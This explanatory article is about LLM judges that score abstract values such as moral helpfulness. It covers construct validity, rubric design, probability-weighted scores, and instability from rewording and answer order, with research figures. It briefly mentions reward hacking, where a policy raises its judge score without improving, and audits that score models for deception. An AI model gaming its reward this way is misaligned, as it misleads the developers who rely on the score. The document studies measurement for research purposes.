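# What LLM judges measure when they score abstract values

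## LLM judges, value objectives and construct validity

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare texts, mostly the outputs of other language models, against a stated criterion. Researchers first used such judges for properties like fluency and relevance. They now also use them for value objectives, which are abstract values they want outputs to show, such as wisdom, respect for a person's autonomy, or good moral reasoning.

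The definition an LLM judge uses to score an abstract value can be very short. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to score responses from 0 to 100 for "alignment", and explains in two sentences that the scale covers adherence to human values, helpfulness and safety. This procedure easily produces a number, but it is harder to say what the number measures, because adherence to human values can't be measured directly the way length can. Psychologists and political scientists face the same difficulty with intelligence and ideology, and discuss it as a problem of construct validity.

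### A friend who cheated

An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. The value objective is "the answer leaves the reader better able to think through a moral question". A student asks an assistant whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. One possible answer is plain:

> I would first find out whether your course requires you to report cheating, and whether the exam is graded on a curve, so that other students lose marks because of her. If they do, your silence harms them. You could also tell her what you know and give her a few days to go to the lecturer herself. Then it may help to ask yourself whether you would do the same if she were a stranger and, if not, why.

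Another is eloquent:

> Few questions test the heart like this one, where loyalty and honesty, each noble and each exacting, call to us from opposite shores. Friendship is a sacred trust, and integrity is the quiet architecture of a life. There are no easy answers here. Sit with the complexity, listen to your conscience, and whatever you choose, choose it with compassion.

The plain answer gives the student facts to look up, an option between reporting and staying silent, and a way to check for favouritism. The eloquent answer teaches the student nothing new and would fit a question about a job offer almost as well. Any good measure of this value objective ranks the plain answer higher.

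### How a judge produces a score

A judge's input contains the criterion and the text to be scored, usually with the question that prompted the text and sometimes with a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, includes typical templates for pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison. In the pointwise template, the judge analyzes a single response step by step and then gives it a whole number from 1 to 10. In the pairwise template, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. For the student's question, a pointwise judge would score each answer separately, while a pairwise judge would compare them directly.

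A third format replaces the overall impression with a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria, with at least 20 criteria per dilemma, all written by people trained in moral philosophy. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and the judge marks it as met or not met. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0.

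*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It tests whether assistants support human agency, the capacity of people to shape their own future. One of its six behaviours, "Encourage Learning", is close to the value in the cheating case. The judge starts from 10 and deducts points for listed faults, including 7 for handing over the final answer, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for giving no direction for further learning. The score cannot fall below zero. In early trials, the researchers found that deducting points worked better than awarding them.

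The judge may write out some reasoning before giving any of these verdicts, and the judge's prompt can control what that reasoning contains. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, requires the judge to first list the constraints it can find in the user's prompt and quote the words that reveal each one. This is meant to make the judge score against that evidence rather than its own background knowledge.

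### Reading a score from probabilities

The simplest way to get a number is to take the digit that the judge writes. More information is available, however. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and before it produces one it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. If the scale runs from 0 to 9, each score is a single token, and *AIR* (2025), a study of preference datasets, computes an expected score by weighting each digit with its probability:

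expected score = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

Suppose a judge gives these invented probabilities for the two answers to the student:

| Answer | p(5) | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Most likely digit | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 6 | 6.1 |
| Eloquent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 6 | 6.9 |

For the plain answer, the sum is 5 × 0.20 + 6 × 0.50 + 7 × 0.30 = 6.1. Someone who looked only at the most likely digit would see a tie at 6, but the expected scores show that the judge rates the eloquent answer higher.

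The choice of scale depends partly on how a model tokenizes numbers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that some models treat a number such as 73 as one token, which allows a scale from 0 to 100, while others split it into digits and are limited to 0–9. Models also assign some probability to tokens that are not scores. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) therefore rescales the probabilities of the permitted options to sum to one, and keeps the unscaled sum as a measure of how far the model complied with the format.

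Expected scores seem to be worth the extra effort. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared them with the most likely scores in 120 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. The expected score was more accurate at picking the response people preferred in 92 of them. Much of the gain came from cases where the most likely scores tied. When the judge gave scores, reasoning first often reduced accuracy because it narrowed the distribution, apparently around one line of argument, and so discarded slight preferences. Smaller models did need to reason first when they had to name a winner directly. The datasets cover general response quality, safety and reasoning problems, so the result concerns how to extract a judge's preference, not whether a preference for the eloquent answer is a preference about moral thinking.

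Reading the verdict from a judge's first token can also mislead, because judges do not always open with their verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges opened with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers forced a verdict from the first token in these cases, swapping the order of the two responses reversed the result 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. *JudgeMoE* (2026) accordingly recommends that anyone who reports a judge's scores also report the score range and the rule for extracting them. Otherwise, two laboratories that use the same model and prompt may be publishing different measurements.

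### Where judges score values

Benchmarks are the most visible use of LLM judges to score abstract values. Judges score moral reasoning, human agency and human flourishing. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), several judge models take on the personas of domain experts and rate answers on dimensions that include character and close relationships. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) extends the practice to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, and scores the values their actions show.

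Developers also use judges in audits. Anthropic has included Petri, an open-source testing tool, in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an auditor model simulates scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour such as deception. A companion tool, Bloom, lets users get a score for any trait they can name. The user names a single behaviour and, according to Anthropic, Bloom generates many scenarios to measure how often that behaviour occurs.

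In training, the judge's score becomes a reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an OpenAI open-weight model on a constitution, a written set of principles, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge each answer against it. The five rules included honesty, avoiding harm and a liking for six named cheeses. The researchers added the cheese rule because they could easily measure whether the model had picked it up. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model being trained scores the rubric items itself.

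People use LLM judges in these settings because there is no answer key that a program could check responses against. A moral dilemma may have several defensible conclusions, so *MoReBench* grades the reasoning rather than the conclusion. Multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute because, when Sturgeon and colleagues tried them, models chose options that did not match what they wrote in free text. Human experts could read every response, but LLM judges cost far less, and the cheaper judges may be nearly as accurate as the expensive ones. On the same set of moral-reasoning criteria, the judge that *MoReBench* adopted cost $1.91 to run and scored 76.3 for accuracy, while GPT-5 cost $156.12 and scored 77.5.

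### Reliability and construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the vocabulary of social-science measurement to computer science. A construct is a property that a score is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or being better able to think through a moral question. An operationalization is the procedure for inferring the construct from things one can observe. For a value judge, it consists of the written instruction, the judge model, the scale and the rule for extracting the score. Jacobs and Wallach's main criticism is that computer scientists tend to treat the operationalization as if it were the construct.

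Reliability is the degree to which scores stay the same when irrelevant conditions change. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher whose score from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that fast, so the measurement was unreliable. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity.

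A score can therefore be reliable but invalid. Suppose someone runs the judge on the student's two answers a hundred times, rewording the instruction each time, and it always gives the plain answer 6.1 and the eloquent one 6.9. The scores are perfectly reliable but rank the answers wrongly, and more runs would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Jacobs and Wallach describe a real case in American health care, where risk models used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Costs are easy to record accurately, but Black patients had had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so less had been spent on them. Black patients made up only 18% of those whom one such model selected for extra help.

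Published stability figures need the same caution. Sturgeon and colleagues reworded the opening of their rubrics in three ways and found nearly identical scores, with an agreement statistic of 0.911, where 1 is perfect. That rules out one source of noise, but a judge that consistently deducted points for the wrong faults would do just as well on this test.

Disciplines divide validity in different ways. Jacobs and Wallach combine several traditions into seven components. The following table applies these components to the judge in the cheating case.

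| Component | Definition | What it would mean for the value judge |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | The scores look plausible. | A sensible person who reads the top and bottom answers accepts the order. |
| Content validity | The operationalization captures the whole construct and nothing else. | The instruction covers what helps a reader think, such as missing facts and overlooked options, and gives no credit for polish. |
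| Convergent validity | The scores correlate with other, already validated measures of the construct. | The scores rise and fall with sound ratings by ethics teachers. |
| Discriminant validity | The scores correlate with measures of other constructs only as far as the constructs are related. | Eloquence or warmth alone does not raise the score. |
| Predictive validity | The scores predict related properties that the operationalization left out. | Students who read high-scoring answers later give better reasons for what they decide. |
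| Hypothesis validity | The scores support well-founded hypotheses about the construct. | Answers by experienced ethics teachers outscore answers by beginners. |
| Consequential validity | The consequences of using the scores are acceptable. | Models that developers select on the score help people think, and do not merely preach better. |

Face validity is the weakest of these for values, because an eloquent answer looks wise at first sight. Content validity has three requirements. If the construct is contested, meaning that people understand the value in conflicting ways, the designer has to state which understanding the score follows. The operationalization also has to use the right ingredients, and it has to combine them correctly. The deduction scheme in *HumanAgencyBench* shows how the third requirement can matter. One model's answer about linear regression incurred 18 points of deductions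 from a maximum of 10. Scores can't fall below zero, so it scored the same as an answer with 10 points of deductions.

Convergent validity can mislead when the comparison measure is unproven. Two judges that both reward eloquence will agree about the student's answers. Jacobs and Wallach warn of a false sense of security in such cases, and argue that validity is "always a matter of degree" and needs several kinds of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published up to 2024 and found evidence for construct validity in only 53.4% of the papers. Where the papers defined what they measured, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, and this was often the case for alignment benchmarks.

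### Four assumptions behind the practice

Chehbouni and colleagues apply this framework to LLM judges in general and identify four assumptions in the literature that promotes using these judges. Their position paper relies on a selective reading of well-known work, mostly about summarisation, data annotation and safety, so its relevance to values is partly inferred.

The first assumption is that a judge can stand in for human judgment. The usual evidence is a correlation with human ratings. This is a claim of convergent validity, and it depends on the ratings being sound. Chehbouni and colleagues trace how the definition of "fluency" changed in work using SummEval, a standard set of human-rated summaries. The original annotators had a definition, a scale from 1 to 5, and five summaries to compare side by side. Of three later papers that tested judges on the same data, one wrote its own definition,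 one gave none, and one added a confusing term to the original. The scales also changed. If researchers define fluency this inconsistently, they are unlikely to do better with a value like wisdom.

The next assumption is that language models are capable evaluators. Chehbouni and colleagues challenge it by citing findings that judges follow their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and that they confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Judges also write coherent explanations for their scores, but few studies check whether those explanations reflect what produced the scores. This part of the critique is the most likely to weaken as models improve, since its evidence comes from models that much stronger ones have since replaced. Better judges would not resolve the objection to the first assumption, because they cannot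 repair a poor set of human ratings.

The third, scalability, becomes a problem when one pipeline uses judges at several stages. A judge may generate training data, label it, supply the reward and then grade the finished model. Judges tend to favour outputs from their own model family, so part of a rise in score can come from this preference. Chehbouni and colleagues consider this a threat to discriminant and predictive validity. The policy (the model in training) may also learn to raise its score without getting better at the task, which is known as reward hacking.

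The last assumption is that judges are cost-effective. Chehbouni and colleagues agree that judges are usually cheaper than people, but object that this comparison leaves out energy use, annotators' lost income, and the influence of a cheap measure on what a field believes about its subject. They compare judges with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers once welcomed it as cheap and scalable, but data quality later declined despite attention checks and screening. For value objectives, the influence on belief may be the most important of these omissions. If a laboratory uses the judge from the cheating case to score a million answers for moral helpfulness, its staff will learn to recognise moral helpfulness from answers like the eloquent one.

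## Turning a value concept into a scoring instruction

Before the judge in the cheating case can score anything, someone has to decide what "morally helpful" means and write it into an instruction. Political scientists face a similar task when they rate countries for democracy. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) described the task as moving through four levels, and AI researchers have since borrowed this scheme.

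### Four levels between a value and a number

The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. For moral helpfulness, this includes giving the right advice, comforting someone in a hard position and teaching someone to reason. The systematized concept is the one formulation a researcher adopts. In the cheating case, it is "the answer leaves the reader better able to think through a moral question". The measure is the procedure that produces scores, here the judge with its instruction and scale. The last level is the scores, which are 6.1 for the plain answer and 6.9 for the eloquent one.

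Each step can lose part of the concept's meaning. When researchers settle on a systematized concept, they discard other meanings. The definition in the cheating case gives no credit for comfort, although a distressed student may need comfort more than options. Some loss is unavoidable, but others can object to it only if the researchers state their choice. Adcock and Collier think a one-sentence definition is not enough, and want researchers to set out the concept's parts and its relation to neighbouring concepts. In the cheating case, the parts might be facts the student lacks, options the student has overlooked and a check on the student's own bias. The neighbouring concepts would include kindness, eloquence and being right about whether to report the friend.

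Writing the scoring instruction is hard because the definition is about an effect on the reader, and the judge is given only the answer. The instruction therefore has to name features of the text that stand in for that effect, and it may name the wrong ones. The judge may also misapply a good instruction. For example, when told to look for overlooked options, it may count "listen to your conscience" as one. People who read the scores may then forget the definition and report that one model is "more moral" than another, which returns them to the background concept. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes validity problems in general as slippage between these levels.

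The scheme also separates two disputes that people easily confuse. Adcock and Collier imagine someone who doubts that Mexico deserved 5 out of 10 for democracy before 2000, when a long-dominant party gave up power. The doubter may think the indicator captures the study's definition of democracy badly, or may reject the definition. Only the first complaint concerns measurement validity. Similarly, if a lecturer thinks a good answer should simply tell the student to report the friend, the lecturer disagrees with the value objective, and improving the judge would not settle the disagreement.

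Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI researchers tend to skip the second level and go straight from the background concept to the measuring instrument. Two of their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, widely used tests of stereotyping that define a stereotype only in general terms. The crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding of the term, and they may have disagreed about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

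Wallach and colleagues illustrate the longer route with the example of text that demeans social groups. They choose the groups, then list linguistic patterns that demean them, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and then count each pattern. Writing these choices down before building anything lets people without technical training criticise them. Members of the groups might point out that the list omits slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

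Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they measured. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a stated and widely agreed definition. "Harmlessness" is one of the contested phenomena they name. In 61.2% of cases the definition treated the phenomenon as a composite, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used an LLM judge at all, so these figures describe benchmarking habits in general. For judges specifically, *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes that users document the systematized concept, how they operationalized it and where the operationalization falls short. It also warns against letting the judge's capabilities determine what the study measures.

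### Leaving something out and letting something in

Adcock and Collier check a measure against its definition by asking whether it omits key elements or includes inappropriate ones. As an example of omission, they cite scholars who included universal suffrage in their definitions of democracy but whose indicators considered only men's right to vote. A political scientist noticed this and added women's suffrage, which changed the scores substantially. Their example of including something inappropriate is an index that measured political competition partly by the share of votes won by parties other than the largest. Critics objected that this share reflects the structure of a country's party system, which is a separate concept.

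Both faults are easy to make when scoring a value. Suppose the instruction in the cheating case covers missing facts and overlooked options but not bias. The plain answer then gets no points for suggesting that the student imagine the cheat as a stranger, although this may be the part the student can reuse in the next dilemma. A model trained on that instruction could drop the suggestion without losing any reward. Now suppose the instruction also gives points for addressing the student with compassion. The eloquent answer's score rises, and the score now partly measures warmth. The definition doesn't include warmth, though it may be good in an answer, and nobody can tell from the total how many points came from it.

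### A judge that counted reports as errors

An instruction that looks exact can also lead a judge to score something outside the intended concept. In a June 2026 preprint on teams of AI agents that plan trips together, Carson Rodrigues reported that sending every agent's output to its teammates raised the team's hallucination rate from 0.492 to 0.658, and concluded that false information was spreading from agent to agent. Rodrigues withdrew that conclusion in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026).

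Each team had a planner, a booking agent and an advisor, and Rodrigues planted errors in their instructions, such as the wrong destination for the booking agent. The June runs saved only the judge's summaries, so nobody can score them again. Rodrigues therefore used a later, unpublished version of the experiment, in which the effect was even larger. In that version, the judge received six true facts and one agent's output, and had to list every fact that the output contradicted. Any statement incompatible with a fact counted as a contradiction.

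That instruction has the judge check whether a wrong value appears in the text, but the study needed to measure whether the agent had accepted the value. The judge therefore marks a planner down for a hallucination even when the planner has caught an error, for example by writing that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona.

To find out how much this mattered, Rodrigues had three judges from three companies label each fact in 1,832 outputs. The labels distinguished wrong values asserted as the output's own claims from wrong values attributed to another source. Adding the rates of the two gives the rate of all mentions, which the original judge had measured. The table compares teams whose agents exchanged no messages with teams whose agents saw everything their teammates wrote.

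| Rate | No messages | Full broadcast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| All mentions of wrong values | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Wrong values attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong values asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last difference runs from −0.046 to +0.004, so these outputs provide no evidence that broadcasting made agents assert more errors. Of the 50 planner and advisor outputs under full broadcast, 49 attributed the wrong destination to someone else without asserting it, and one gave the correct destination.

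A judge that overcounts equally in both conditions does little harm to a comparison, because the error cancels out. Here it could not cancel. Agents that read their teammates' messages have more wrong claims to report, so the overcount grew with the very thing under test:

change in mentions = change in assertions + change in attributions

Rodrigues also calculated the maximum possible distortion. The planner and the advisor wrote five of every eight judged outputs, and the wrong city affected two of the six facts (the destination and the airport). If they reported the wrong city every time, they would add 5/8 × 2/6 = 0.208 to the mention rate. They actually added 0.204, even though they never adopted the error.

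A stronger judge would not have solved this. When Rodrigues scored the three new judges on the original question, they reproduced most of the original effect. A developer who chose between team designs using that score would also end up favouring agents that keep quiet about disagreements.

The re-scoring is limited because its labels come from language models and no human has checked them yet. The agents' prompts also invited them to flag conflicts, although attributed errors still rose when Rodrigues removed the invitations. In later trials with Claude models as judges, broadcasting lowered asserted errors by 0.051 if two judges had to agree and raised them by 0.016 if one was enough. It is therefore unclear whether broadcasting has a small effect on asserted errors, but neither figure is close to the original increase of 0.265.

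The same confusion can easily arise with values. A criterion such as "the answer considers both loyalty and honesty" seems to require moral reasoning, but an eloquent answer can meet it by just naming the two values and calling them noble.

### A word, a paragraph or a list

Designers can give the judge only a value word, a paragraph describing a principle, or a list of criteria. The instructions below are invented examples for the cheating case.

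| Form | Instruction | What the judge has to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Value word | Rate the moral helpfulness of this answer from 0 to 9. | What moral helpfulness is, what shows it in a text, and how much each part counts |
| Paragraph | A morally helpful answer leaves the reader better able to think through the question. It adds something the reader did not have, and does not just sound wise. Rate the answer from 0 to 9. | What counts as adding something, and how to weigh a useful fact against a useful question |
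| List | Give 3 points for each: the answer states a relevant fact the student may not know; it offers an option between reporting and silence; it gives the student a way to check for favouritism. | Whether a borderline passage meets a criterion |

When a scoring instruction names a value without defining it, the score depends on the definition the judge model has learned, and different models seem to have learned different ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that reasonably self-consistent judges still disagreed substantially with one another, and concluded that they share no common definition of safety.

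How much a written definition adds depends on the concept. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had language models sort political texts into categories, using either the category names alone or the full codebook in which social scientists define them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the codebook raised F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, from 0.591 to 0.704 on reports of political violence in Pakistan, but F1 fell from 0.664 to 0.652 on American protest reports. The protest categories have everyday names such as "rally" and "march", so definitions may have added little. Values like wisdom also have everyday names, but people agree much less about what those names cover.

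Defining a value in a paragraph narrows its meaning but still leaves decisions to the judge. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model has to settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous criterion to return a verdict, and that even a fairly detailed rubric leaves borderline cases to the model. One risk, which the paper calls "normative smuggling," is that the model's own value commitments shape a verdict that appears to follow from the rubric.

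Lists leave the judge the least room for interpretation, and they make omissions easy to spot. But the author has to foresee what a good answer will contain. The list in the table gives no credit to an answer that helps the student in some fourth way, and it would be useless for a question about a job offer. *MoReBench* avoids the second problem by using a separate list for every dilemma. Adcock and Collier point out that a measure capturing the whole concept may be so complex that it is hard to use and expensive to apply, so researchers have to judge when further additions stop being worthwhile.

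Trial and error does not reliably improve these instructions. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) cites an experiment in which 20 people revised a labelling prompt without correct labels to compare against. After four or more rounds, only 9 had improved its accuracy. Someone who rewords a value instruction after looking at the scores is in much the same position.

### What written principles leave open

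Some researchers try to avoid the instruction writer's blind spots by inferring principles from people's choices. In Inverse Constitutional AI, researchers give a language model pairs of responses, marked to show which one a person preferred, and the model generates principles that would explain the choices. The researchers then test how well the resulting list, or constitution, predicts choices that weren't used to derive it.

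An annotator's choice between two responses is weak evidence of the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses politely ask for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator wrote that the shorter response seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". The longer response was also more complete and named the words the assistant could not interpret, so a principle inferred from the choice alone might have rewarded detail when the annotator cared about tone.

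The same could happen with the student's two answers. If a panel of ethics teachers prefers the plain one, a model might infer that good moral advice is short or free of metaphors. Bell and colleagues therefore derive principles from the reasons people give for their choices. They also add general statements of what people want from AI, because a principle that models already follow rarely decides which of two responses people prefer, so it tends to go unnoticed. People in their survey preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone.

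Even a good list of principles does not specify how to combine them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same inferred principles in two ways to three datasets of people's preferences between chatbot responses. In one, an LLM judge read the whole list and picked the better response. In the other, a model voted for a response under each principle separately, and the majority decided. The two procedures agreed on 73.4% of comparisons, where coin flips would agree on half.

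The LLM judge predicted 64.5% of people's choices correctly, compared with 60.7% for the majority vote. Clifford and colleagues suggest that part of the judge's accuracy does not come from the principles, because a judge that reads the whole list can bring in criteria the list lacks and settle conflicts by its own preferences. Their next result fits this explanation. After they discarded weak principles and rewrote ambiguous ones using counterexamples, the two procedures agreed on 78.4% of comparisons and were almost equally accurate, at 65.5% and 64.6%.

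Single principles were ambiguous too. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time. When the same model repeated the task, it agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. So most of the disagreement between models was noise that also appears within a single model, and roughly eight percentage points came from models interpreting the same words differently. Language models wrote all of these principles, and many were vague. A carefully written definition of a value may produce more agreement, but that would need to be checked with the same test.

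### The familiar neighbour

All three forms of instruction leave gaps, and a judge may fill them by scoring the nearest familiar concept. Models are trained on many texts about politeness, balance and sensitivity, but probably few about whether an answer leaves its reader better able to think. If judges do make this substitution, the eloquent answer got its 6.9 for balance and warmth rather than for helping its reader think. This is a hypothesis, and the closest tests of it use familiar concepts, mostly from social science, rather than new values.

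*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct of these tests. Three recent models labeled the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. If a model relied only on its built-in version of a concept, changing the definition would matter no more than rewording it. To check this, the researchers also paraphrased some definitions without changing the rules. Competing definitions changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, and paraphrases changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. For every concept and every model, changing the definition had a larger effect than paraphrasing, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0.

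This counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, since recent models clearly respond to definitions. However, the 61.0% came from Claude Sonnet 5 on fake news, where some definitions depend on facts about the news outlet and the texts were single sentences without such facts. Sonnet gave nearly every text the same label under most prompts, so the figure is weak evidence of how it read individual texts. A value judge similarly lacks the information it needs when it is told to score an effect on a reader it cannot observe.

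At the other extreme, hate speech, arguably the concept closest to a value, had the lowest sensitivity. Definitions may barely change the models' existing concept of hate speech. The definitions may also agree on most of the texts, because Mamaev and colleagues drew the hate-speech texts at random, while their protest and assassination samples deliberately included borderline cases. Competing definitions can differ in length and style as well as content, which a paraphrase does not control for. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) addresses this by matching definitions for length, register and number of examples.

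Mishra and colleagues tested whether Mistral-7B followed a category's name or its definition by shuffling the codebook so that each definition stood under another category's name. On the American protest reports, the model's answers matched the original meaning of the name 55.8% of the time and the definition in the prompt 10.8% of the time. With 49 categories of party policy, the figures were 30.3% and 3.2%. Further training on human-labelled texts made the models more accurate on the normal task and more likely to answer according to the original meanings, but it did not reliably make them follow the definitions more. Accuracy against existing labels is therefore poor evidence that a judge applies the definition it was given.

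Mistral-7B is a small, old model, and no sensible designer would define "rally" as a march. A related test is closer to how judges work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical answers, and reversed the meaning of the criteria without changing the answers. The judge's verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of the pairs with answers by Gemma and 32.2% of those by LLaMA. Some of the failures may be due to the reversed criteria, which a small model wrote, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its supposed opposite. Still, the rates are so low that the judge probably relied heavily on its general impression of the answer.

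The findings are compatible if a judge follows a definition close to a word's usual meaning more readily than one that departs from it. A designer who calls a new value "wisdom" would then risk having the judge score the usual meaning instead, which the eloquent answer may fit well. Examples might help more than further explanation. When Mishra and colleagues added labelled examples that matched the shuffled definitions, the models followed the new meanings substantially more often. In the cheating case, this would mean showing the judge other dilemmas in which a plain, useful answer scores high and a polished, empty one scores low.

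## How stable a judge's scores are

Suppose the judge in the cheating case gives the plain answer a 6 today and an 8 tomorrow. The change could come from random sampling, a reworded instruction, the order of the two answers, a different rating scale or a different judge model. Researchers need to measure these sources separately because fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

### Repeated sampling and rewording

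A language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran judges five times on the same texts with the same prompt. They measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 near zero temperature and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7.

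Researchers can easily reduce sampling noise by scoring a text many times and averaging the results, or by computing the expected score from the judge's token probabilities. Neither method helps if the score depends on the exact wording of the instruction.

Subasic and colleagues measured how much scores depend on a prompt's wording by giving five judge models four paraphrases of each original prompt, with the temperature near zero. Agreement across the wordings, measured by kappa, averaged 0.40. It was 0.69 for whether an answer is grounded in the evidence provided and 0.47 for correctness, but 0.39 for whether a reply is interesting and 0.26 for its overall quality. Ten people who rated texts under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Value objectives resemble "interesting" more than "grounded", so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how stable value scores are.

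Some of this instability may be legitimate. One paraphrase changes the question from whether a response is understandable to whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". The second standard is stricter, because a reader can understand a response that is hard to read. People who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100. But prompts that were closer in meaning on an automatic measure did not produce more agreement, so shifts in meaning probably don't explain all of the instability. Instructions about an abstract value are even harder to reword without slightly changing the definition.

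Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated rewording from sampling noise by judging each item four times, twice under each of two wordings. The cost of rewording is then a difference:

cost of rewording = agreement with itself on the same wording − agreement across wordings

If a judge gives the same verdict on 95% of items when the prompt is repeated and on 85% when it is reworded, rewording lowers agreement by 10 percentage points. A very noisy judge can look insensitive to wording because it has little agreement left to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore interpreted this difference only for judges that agreed with themselves at least 90% of the time. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The drop was largest, about three times the next largest, when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Within a model family, larger models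 were not reliably more stable.

A judge's overall agreement with reference labels can stay constant while individual verdicts flip in opposite directions, which matters when each verdict decides what a model learns. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of tool use, measured overall agreement. It found that changing the temperature moved one judge's agreement by at most 0.6 percentage points, while changing the prompt's format moved agreement by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and model. The effect of format differed for a second pairing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) looked at individual questions and found that a second prompt template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Its sample was only ten questions with two judges, and questions that were already close were the most affected.

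### The order of the answers

A pairwise judge may favour an answer because of its position. Repeating the comparison in the same order cannot reveal this, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found that high repeatability often concealed severe position bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the more accurate ones reversed their verdicts less often when the order changed, though they still sometimes did.

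*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara et al., 2026) proposes a datasheet for judges, like those for physical instruments. Dark current is the signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness. A judge's dark current is how often it picks one of two identical or empty answers when it could declare a tie.

The datasheet also covers pairs of answers that contain the same required points in different words. The judge sees each pair in both orders. If it picks the same answer twice, it is responding to the wording or style. If it picks the same position twice, it is responding to the order. It may also state a preference in one order and a tie in the other, which counts half because only one of the two verdicts is a preference:

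unwarranted preferences = same answer twice + same position twice + ½ × preference in one order only

The table gives the rates for three open models.

| Judge | Dark current | Unwarranted preferences | Same answer twice | Same position twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.033 | 0.967 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.000 | 0.992 | 0.450 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.000 | 0.258 | 0.000 | 0.083 |

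For the largest model, 35% of the pairs produced a preference in only one order, so the sum is 0 + 0.083 + 0.175 = 0.258. The two smaller models have equally bad totals, but for different reasons. Llama mostly chose by position, so scoring both orders would cancel most of its errors. The 14B Qwen model consistently preferred one phrasing over another in 45% of pairs, which swapping the order would not correct.

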